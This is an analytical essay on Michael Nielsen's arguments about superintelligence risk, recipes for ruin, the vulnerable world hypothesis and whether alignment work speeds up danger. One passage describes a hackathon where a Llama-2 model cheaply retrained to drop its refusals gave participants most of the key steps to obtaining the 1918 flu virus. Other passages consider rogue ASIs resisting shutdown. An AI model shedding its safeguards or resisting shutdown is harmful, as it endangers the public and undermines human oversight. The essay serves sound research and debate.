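Something a little like Ice-9 has happened before. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved the modern form of photosynthesis and began to fill the air with oxygen, which had been only a trace gas. The oxygen very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. So something new and microscopic that copies itself can change a whole planet, but this change was very slow, which makes it weak evidence about what a teenager could do in a month.

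Nielsen opened his 2026 talk with a more recent surprise, the 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and measured 15. They had assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in the bomb would do nothing, but it turned into tritium, which fuels the reaction. The fallout killed a disputed number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a thermonuclear explosion wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about the lithium and not the atmosphere. Castle Bravo required a national weapons programme, so it was nothing like a recipe for ruin, but it shows that outstanding scientists can miss a deadly possibility in materials they are already using.

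The last two steps depend on people. Users can often strip the safeguards from an AI system, and some developers will never install them. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives Aum Shinrikyo as an example of who would use a recipe for ruin. This Japanese doomsday cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Their chemical and biological attacks harmed thousands of people but fell far short of that aim. Nielsen adds that many more people want power over others than want the world to end, and that in a vulnerable world the competition for power could be just as dangerous.

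This kind of disaster requires four hopes to fail. Nielsen listed them in 2023: that no recipe for ruin exists, that ASIs can't find one, that the safeguards hold, and that nobody is both willing and able to use one. He has strong doubts about all four. If each hope had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail about 6% of the time. Nielsen doesn't give these figures, but they show how someone could be unsure about each hope and still find the total risk alarming. Besides recipes for ruin, he also finds loss of control plausible, and treats it as a special case of the same problem.

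### How vulnerable is the world?

Bostrom had published a similar idea in 2019 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines a 1933 in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. Even in his optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance.

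His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is the present one, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

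A recipe for ruin has to be cheap and easy, but Bostrom's hypothesis could also be true because of an expensive weapon that only governments can build. Bostrom also sets a lower threshold for disaster. He counts it as devastation if 15% of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. In 2025 Nielsen wrote of technologies that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it, and described his version as slightly different and more extreme. Evidence for Bostrom's hypothesis is therefore not necessarily evidence that recipes for ruin exist. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

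In his 2023 notes on Bostrom's paper, Nielsen gave the rough opposite a name, the Friendly World Hypothesis. He had implicitly believed it for most of his life. He had also first thought that the existence of recipes for ruin depended only on physics and current technology, but decided that this was too simple. A disease can devastate one population and hardly affect another that has immunity. Fire, which people on Earth mostly survive, might be a recipe for ruin on a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect it until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. (Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry himself.)

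By 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He believes bioengineering now plausibly lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. A yes-or-no question makes vulnerability sound like a fixed fact of nature, while a question of degree allows that people can change the answer through what they develop and how they govern it. Nielsen objects to "probability of doom" for much the same reason.

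Any such effort might fail against some dangers. In 2024 Nielsen described "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever other technologies exist. One example would be a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, although he considers this implausible. The only protection would be to avoid the branches of science that lead to it.

### What an ASI could find by thinking

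Even if recipes for ruin exist, an ASI may be unable to find them for a long time. Nielsen describes three barriers to discovery. The intellectual barrier is that some ideas are hard to find even for a superhuman mind, although many of them, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check once found. The resource barrier is that some discoveries require more than intelligence. Very clever physicists could not find the Higgs boson without an enormous particle accelerator. The experimental barrier is that some facts have to be observed. Someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power might work out that DNA is possible, but not that human bodies use it, because that depends on the accidents of evolution.

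Nielsen therefore rejects the idea that an ASI could discover everything just by thinking. He expects it to do best where people already have very accurate theories. One of his examples is public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. Its inventors found a new phenomenon that had in some sense been hidden in existing ideas about computation. Nielsen expects ASI to find many more such phenomena. But an accurate theory doesn't make every consequence easy to find. By 2023, physicists had spent some 20 years studying water from first principles and, as far as Nielsen knew, still couldn't derive the standard equations of fluid flow.

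He may also underestimate how little evidence a superintelligence would need. Nielsen once wrote on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have worked out nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun was enough to suggest that very large explosions were possible, since nobody could explain what powered it. Nielsen accepted that very intelligent minds can sometimes deduce a surprising amount from little evidence.

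AI results in mathematics and cryptography from later in 2026 offer a test of his claim, though Nielsen did not make the comparison. A cipher is a good case because it is completely specified, so an attacker doesn't need to observe any missing facts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

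The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to judge whether the theorem matches the intended claim. The post adds that many of the exciting recent results in mathematics also come with machine-checkable proofs. AI is making rapid progress on problems whose answers are hard to find but comparatively easy to check, as one would expect from Nielsen's account of the intellectual barrier.

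In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they "have always existed". The companies reported them to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

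These discoveries support Nielsen's claim about fields with exact theories, because finding the flaws required no new facts about the physical world. The discoveries are much weaker evidence about biology or new materials, where an ASI would still need experiments. Broken encryption could do great damage, but it isn't a recipe for ending humanity. Outsiders can't judge how serious the December findings are because the details are secret.

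### Three persuasion paradoxes

In physics, evidence can force people to accept ideas they dislike. As a teenager, Nielsen thought it obviously wrong that time could pass at different rates for different observers, until the facts forced him to accept it. He sees few people change their minds this way about ASI. At first he blamed poor work, but he came to think that the subject itself makes strong arguments difficult. He gave three reasons for this, which he calls persuasion paradoxes.

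The most direct way to show that a technology could end humanity is to explain exactly how, but a convincing explanation would also help someone do it. Nielsen compares this to your boss asking you to make the case for firing you, a task you'd be better off doing badly. His 2026 talk included a section on specific viruses that could cause pandemics. The information was all public and made the talk more concrete, but he cut the section from the published text because he saw no good reason to collect such details in one place. He noted that critics can call a discussion too vague if it leaves out the details and irresponsible if it includes them.

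There is historical evidence for this paradox. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor said in a published interview that there was a very simple way to make a nuclear weapon, and his remarks prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs. Private warnings can have a similar effect. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein took a detailed case about nuclear weapons to President Roosevelt, and the United States went on to build the bomb. But secrecy also protects bad arguments, since someone with no scenario can refuse to describe one. And people can sometimes explain a danger without supplying a recipe. Nielsen mentions scientists who had been working towards a new kind of synthetic organism, but explained the dangers in the journal *Science* and abandoned the work.

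A sufficiently convincing argument can also lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. If someone had shown around 1940 that nuclear weapons would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Nielsen concedes in a footnote that this paradox is much less specific to ASI than the first. It mainly makes warnings hard to judge afterwards, since a disaster that people prevented can look like a false alarm. It hardly hinders persuasion, because it arises only after people have been persuaded. People also don't always act strongly enough on a good argument. Nielsen cites the rapid growth of renewable energy as a response to climate change, but by his own figures fossil fuel use was often still growing.

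The third paradox is that if a human can describe a path to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't require a superhuman mind. Nielsen borrows the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's phrase "an opaque wall across the future". The paradox prevents anyone from describing an ASI's most ingenious plan. But an ASI might also be dangerous because it could carry out a plan that humans already understand, more cheaply or quickly than they can. People can also rule some things out, since an ASI can't break the laws of physics. The oracle questions largely avoid this paradox because they are about what matter can do, not what an ASI would think of.

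All three also make it harder to argue against the risk. The lack of a detailed scenario is normally a fair reason to doubt a danger, but it counts for less when people have good reasons to keep their scenarios to themselves. Their silence isn't evidence for the danger either.

### Intuitions, simple models and self-interest

In 2023 Nielsen thought the evidence was so weak that many people were choosing their positions by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". His later explanations are more generous. In 2024 he attributed much of the disagreement to the intuitions people acquire over thousands of hours of training. Physicists and chemists learn how much power can be hidden in ordinary matter. Economists know more about scarcity, which physicists often understand poorly, but they usually have little feeling for this hidden power. Nielsen suspects that this is why many economists don't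 find existential risk convincing.

This explains why people disagree but not who is right. Physicists may overestimate the danger because their training focuses on the surprises that turned out to be spectacular. This explanation also can't account for disputes within a single field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both helped create modern neural networks, yet Hinton warns of an existential threat that LeCun dismisses. In 2025 Nielsen described a long email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who considers the Vulnerable World Hypothesis extremely unlikely. Neither could prove his case. Nielsen expects the arrival of ASI to settle the matter, and hopes he turns out to be wrong.

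By then he had rejected self-interest as the main cause of the disagreement. He points out that many prominent people who worry about ASI have given up fortunes they could have made by building it, and that the sceptics have far more interest in staying alive than in getting rich. But later in the same talk he says that capital shapes people's beliefs to suit the short-term interests of companies. The two positions are compatible if people sincerely hold beliefs that their incentives helped to form. In that case, self-interest matters more than he first suggested.

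In 2025, Nielsen argues that people disagree about the risk mainly because they differ in how far they trust simple models and rough arguments. He compares the debate over ASI to the debate over climate change in the early twentieth century, when two Swedish scientists disagreed. Svante Arrhenius had calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, but Knut Ångström thought the gas already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus came in the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen says that arguments about ASI are still at the early stage, and that better models may not settle them as they settled the climate debate, because nobody can reliably predict what a system far more intelligent than humans will do.

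### Fixing problems as they arise

Sceptics can accept much of Nielsen's argument, including that the world may be vulnerable and that ASI may help people discover dangerous technologies. In the reply he considers best, they argue that people will meet many smaller problems first and deal with them as they come, as they dealt with the ozone hole through the Montreal Protocol, and that ASI will help. Nielsen agrees that this is how humanity has usually stayed safe. For every failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol, he says, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems institutions largely overcame. He expects the approach to keep working in the short term, so people who worry about existential risk will mostly seem wrong. This makes his position hard to test, because several good years would fit both views.

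Nielsen argues that institutions need time to adapt, and that ASI may not give them enough. Even experts can misjudge a new weapon. Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser to President Truman, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, yet he told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also argues that a simple weapon may have no simple defence, and that the defence often requires a whole society to act together, which takes much longer than a discovery. He acknowledges a good counterargument, which is that someone in 5,000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have expected ruin, without foreseeing the rule of law or democracy. But he thinks it would be foolish to assume that governance will improve fast enough this time.

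The cryptographic findings of December 2026 give some support to both sides. The companies reported the flaws to the government, and replacement standards already existed, much as a sceptic would hope. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their systems to those standards until the first half of 2027, even after bringing forward a deadline that had been several years away. A delay like that may be tolerable for encryption, but it could be fatal if the discovery were a recipe for ruin.

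## Why Nielsen thinks alignment work may raise the risk, and what to do instead

If the main danger is the power ASI would give whoever controls it, an obedient system could still be disastrous. Nielsen also argues that much technical alignment work, though meant to lower the risk, probably raises it. Alignment techniques make AI systems do what customers want and stop them from embarrassing the companies that sell them. That attracts customers, then investors and talented researchers, so more capable systems arrive sooner. But users can remove the safeguards, and other developers can build similar systems without any. The power to do great damage therefore spreads sooner too, and institutions have less time to prepare for it.

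### Tay, ChatGPT and removable safeguards

Nielsen's usual example is RLHF. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that quickly learned from its users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. OpenAI later used RLHF to make ChatGPT far more polite, and people adopted it faster than almost any earlier consumer product. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, Nielsen wrote in 2023, newspapers would still be mentioning AI occasionally on page 19. He compares alignment techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so making them safe to store also allows people to build an arsenal.

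The biologist Kevin Esvelt's group tested language model safeguards at a hackathon. Participants tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic flu virus by putting openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama-2-70B, a model whose weights Meta had released. The standard version usually refused. The other, retrained for only a few hundred dollars to remove its refusals, gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nielsen acknowledges that participants could have found the information in other ways, though perhaps more slowly.

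He sees the same weakness in Evo 2, a biological model from the Arc Institute trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. Its designers left out the viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so the model performs badly on them. Nielsen writes that this "isn't a serious approach to safety," because the designers also released the model and its training code. Others can therefore add the missing knowledge, and gene therapy companies have commercial reasons to do so.

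A company can make this kind of retraining much harder by keeping its weights private. Nielsen replies that ideas spread anyway, because researchers move between companies and costs fall quickly. GPT-3 was huge and very expensive in 2020, but within four years many open models were far better, and some cost relatively little to train. He also thinks unrestricted systems are easier to build in principle, because "understand the world as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while safeguards depend on what a society currently considers acceptable. A military or a criminal group will set different limits.

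### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, had already considered the charge that it did harm. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he stands by his reasons for working on it between 2017 and 2020. He doesn't think every improvement to RLHF is progress on alignment, and says research should address real alignment problems. But he denies that the technique made much commercial difference, calling it "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argues that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that cruder fixes can deal with many of the obvious faults.

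One reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, since RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. (GPT-3 is a better comparison than Tay, which kept learning from hostile users after its release.) The reader guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Another commenter doubted that Christiano's work was necessary for any of this. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning, so he would probably have produced RLHF or something equally good without it.

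Nielsen admired the integrity of Christiano's essay, but thought Christiano was only partly facing up to how much his work would hasten ASI. In 2026 he called the essay "thoughtful but unconvincing". Nielsen never estimates how much sooner ASI will arrive because of RLHF, or addresses the argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway. This is the main gap in his case, because bringing ChatGPT forward by a few months would have done much less harm than bringing it forward by five years.

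### From a dilemma to an accusation

In 2023, Nielsen imagined being asked whether he opposed practical alignment work, and answered, "No! Not exactly." He described an "alignment dilemma". Humanity may have no chance of building safe systems unless people do this work, and researchers learn fastest when they can test their ideas on real systems. Yet the work may hasten a disaster while hardly improving the chance of avoiding it. Nielsen was "genuinely torn", and regretted that the dilemma divides people who should be natural collaborators.

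By December 2024, Nielsen thought technical alignment was at most a small part of making ASI safe, and that on its own it would likely make matters worse. His strongest statement came in a June 2025 postscript to an essay from that April, where he writes that he believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He adds that he has "never so desperately hoped" to be totally wrong.

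Nielsen doesn't accuse these researchers of bad faith. He imagines 10,000 people working sincerely on safety, 1,000 of whom happen to have interests that suit the AI companies. If the companies hire 300 people, they will choose from those 1,000. The other 9,000 struggle for money and time, and the kind of safety work the companies like comes to dominate the field. Nielsen has heard people at the leading companies say that only insiders can contribute meaningfully. His example shows how a field could come to overrate alignment without anyone being dishonest, but not that this has happened.

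Nielsen criticises the companies themselves more strongly. OpenAI initially promised to be open, non-profit and subject to a board that put humanity above profit, and Anthropic promised to concentrate on research rather than on products that drive the market. In 2024 he wrote that neither had kept its promises. He advises people not to work for such companies unless the companies are making major sacrifices for safety now, including giving up growth.

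Nielsen's accusation that alignment researchers speed up AI is in tension with his claim that the market will always supply plenty of alignment work, so one more researcher adds little. If a company would otherwise have hired someone else, the researcher it did hire hardly speeds up AI either. The accusation fits the early researchers better, because they developed the techniques before companies knew how valuable those techniques were.

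### Loss of control as a special case

Nielsen still takes the possibility of a rogue ASI seriously, and he rejects several common reassurances about it. He expects people to build systems with goals of their own, because traders, armies and lonely people will all pay for them. He also rejects the claim that humans would never hand over so much power, because the Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles automatically if its leaders were killed. Turning off a harmful ASI could be as hard as turning off Facebook, because powerful interests would depend on it.

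Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case because the danger comes from the system's power, whether the system directs itself or obeys a doomsday cult. He thinks concentrating on this special case has had two bad effects. People who find a machine rebellion far-fetched dismiss existential risk altogether, and people who find it plausible go into alignment and neglect everything else.

In the postscript, Nielsen compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A good swimmer with weak arms who wants to make the Olympic team should strengthen her arms. But if she makes arm strength her goal, the training will eventually make her a worse swimmer. He likewise thinks that safe ASI requires aligned systems, but that people have mistaken this subsidiary goal for the main one.

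Nielsen admits to one simplification in his April essay. The essay called a rogue ASI a recipe for ruin, but the first ASI will probably be far too expensive to count as one. He expects cheap ASIs to follow.

### Objections from people who put alignment first

Some critics say Nielsen is really talking about misuse. He grants that this is "in some sense literally true", but says it misses the point, because how people tackle rogue systems affects the danger from misuse. The criticism is somewhat understandable, since in 2023 he himself wished for more attention to misuse and less to a malevolent takeover.

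Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, raised the possibility of a singleton, an ASI that dominates all others. Its aims would decide everyone's future, so alignment would be the goal. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be subsidiary, and that the market would still supply it. He thinks alignment work has probably made a singleton less likely to arise but would bring it sooner if it does, and calls the issue "genuinely very complicated". His reply concerns where an extra researcher is most useful. It does not answer Byrnes's main point, because if a singleton is coming, work on institutions cannot make up for giving it the wrong aims.

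Chris Leong, commenting on the EA Forum's copy of Nielsen's essay, argued that better institutions and defences only buy time, while an aligned ASI could provide a stable, long-term solution. A commenter on LessWrong suggested aligning ASI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. The essay's postscript partly answers both. It argues that unless one organisation rises to "totalitarian dominance", others will build ASIs too, and some won't adopt the principle. So the stable solution seems to require the concentration of power that Nielsen fears.

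Another LessWrong commenter agreed that ASI could be dangerous whether or not humans can control it, but argued that what to do depends on whether they can. If control is possible, countries and companies should coordinate to develop ASI carefully. If it isn't, the best strategy is very different and less clear, and might mean pausing, trying to make ASI benevolent from the start, or preparing to live alongside it. Nielsen says that control is not fundamental to averting the risk either, but the commenter is more convincing on this point, because the case for a permanent halt is much stronger if nobody could ever control the system. On the EA Forum, Sharmake still considered alignment work beneficial overall but, for the reasons Nielsen gives, no longer thought it was the top priority.

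### What the market supplies

Market-supplied safety is safety that companies have a commercial reason to provide. Markets provide it well when a danger harms customers quickly and visibly. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had several fatal crashes soon after it was introduced in 1952. Sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers studied what had gone wrong. Over the past 50 years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50. Nielsen asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make. The man said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which passengers hate but which would be very slightly safer.

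Non-market safety is safety that companies have no short-term commercial reason to supply. It matters most when harm is slow, hard to see or falls on other people. Refrigerators needed both market and non-market safety. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). This protected customers but damaged the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to understand the damage, and governments needed treaties to fix it. Even then, it helped that DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had spent more than a decade looking for substitutes and stood to profit from the change.

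Nielsen believes nearly all technical alignment work at the leading companies also serves their business goals. He expects the worst effects of ASI to resemble the damage from CFCs, in that dangerous capabilities will stay hidden in useful systems for a long time and no single company will clearly be to blame.

In 2024 Nielsen wrote that the fastest-growing companies will dominate in the long run, and that they will support safety work that helps growth and tend to suppress safety work that hinders it. A hard test of this view would be a model that behaves perfectly but gives its users too much power, because its developer would have a strong commercial reason to release it.

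### Making the world safer instead of the matches

Nielsen's alternative is what he calls external alignment, which means making the world outside the AI system safe. His model is fire. People don't prevent fires mainly by making safer matches. They use building codes, fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire brigades, most of which nobody notices. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire and lost another $55 billion to it, about 1.9% of GDP altogether, according to National Fire Protection Association estimates that Nielsen cites. (In 2026 he put the spending at more than $300 billion, which apparently includes the losses.)

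Matches are a slightly unlucky example, because there are safety matches, which light only on a special surface. They prevent some accidents but not arson, and Nielsen's view of aligned AI is similar. The larger weakness of the comparison is that societies learned fire safety over thousands of years from countless fires, most of them small, while an engineered pandemic might not leave much chance to learn.

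For biology, external alignment could mean cleaning the air in buildings or, more speculatively, wearable devices that detect a pathogen and adjust the wearer's immune response. When Nielsen raises such measures with alignment researchers, they usually agree that governance matters too. He finds this answer too narrow, because governments can't change the laws of physics, and because external alignment has historically been slower and far more expensive than making a product safer. He also thinks the work never ends, since even ASIs that had wiped out humanity would face the same problem with their own successors.

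### Wise optimism and coceleration

In the 2024 essay, Nielsen describes a wise optimist as someone who accepts that the risk is serious and works to overcome it. A foolish optimist denies the risk, like a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and carries on as if nothing were wrong. Nielsen finds some hope in the past four centuries, when individuals gained far more destructive power but violence declined because cooperation and institutions improved faster.

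Nielsen thinks wise optimism leads to a policy he calls coceleration, which means developing both safety and capabilities, provided that safety stays sufficient. He intends the word as a verb for Bostrom's differential technological development, the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks. A similar idea is d/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and Buterin puts more weight on technologies that let people protect themselves without a central authority.

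Under Nielsen's definition, a cocelerationist has to slow capabilities down if safety is falling behind, so coceleration is compatible with the "pause or slowdown" he recommends in 2025. When he began thinking about the subject in depth, his instinct was simply to stop development. By the end of 2024 he considered coceleration at least worth developing as an alternative. He would choose a future shared with many kinds of artificial and enhanced minds if he trusted the organisations trying to build it, but he did not.

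Nielsen suggests that people deciding what to work on ask whether the work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He thinks building capacity elsewhere is nearly always the better contribution. The question is hard to answer because research on governance and defence will itself rely more and more on AI, which will bring the companies money and influence. Nielsen struggles with this in his own work and asks readers for ideas.

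Open models are another difficult case. In 2023 Nielsen thought the argument for them failed completely in the long term, because giving too much power to more people makes the problem worse. By 2025 he was "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of them, because outsiders can test them more thoroughly.

One of his proposals is a tax on dangerous AI, set to match the harm a system does to third parties. He concedes that nobody knows how to calculate it. Even for carbon dioxide, whose emissions are measurable, the US government's estimate of the damage per tonne went from about $50 under Obama to less than $10 under Trump, then to more than $200 under Biden. Nielsen suggests starting with narrower taxes, for example on security vulnerabilities.

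### Surveillance without a surveillance state

Nielsen thinks long-run safety from ASI will probably require more surveillance, just as fire alarms, nuclear inspections and air traffic control depend on watching for trouble. He dislikes this conclusion because surveillance gives the people watching power over the people being watched. He asks whether there could be "provably beneficial surveillance", which would prevent catastrophes while protecting liberal values through its technical design, so that nobody would have to trust the authorities to behave well.

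His most detailed example is the mail-order DNA industry. Companies that make about 80% of the world's synthetic DNA belong to a consortium whose members voluntarily check customers and compare orders with a database of regulated pathogens. The checks are rudimentary. Members also keep records of every order for at least eight years, which could expose customers' research to spies and hackers.

Cryptographers have proposed improvements, and a project called SecureDNA has built some of them into a prototype. The screening service would compare encrypted sequences, so it would never learn what a customer had ordered. The list of dangerous sequences would also stay secret, so that attackers couldn't use it as a guide. If a new pathogen appeared, an independent authority could use something like a search warrant to unlock a matching record and identify the customer.

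Cryptography can't remove the need for trust altogether. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation, had sent them. His expertise and access to anthrax came from a programme meant to protect the public. In 2026 Nielsen asked whether surveillance could provide safety without authoritarian control, and answered, "Not with current understanding."
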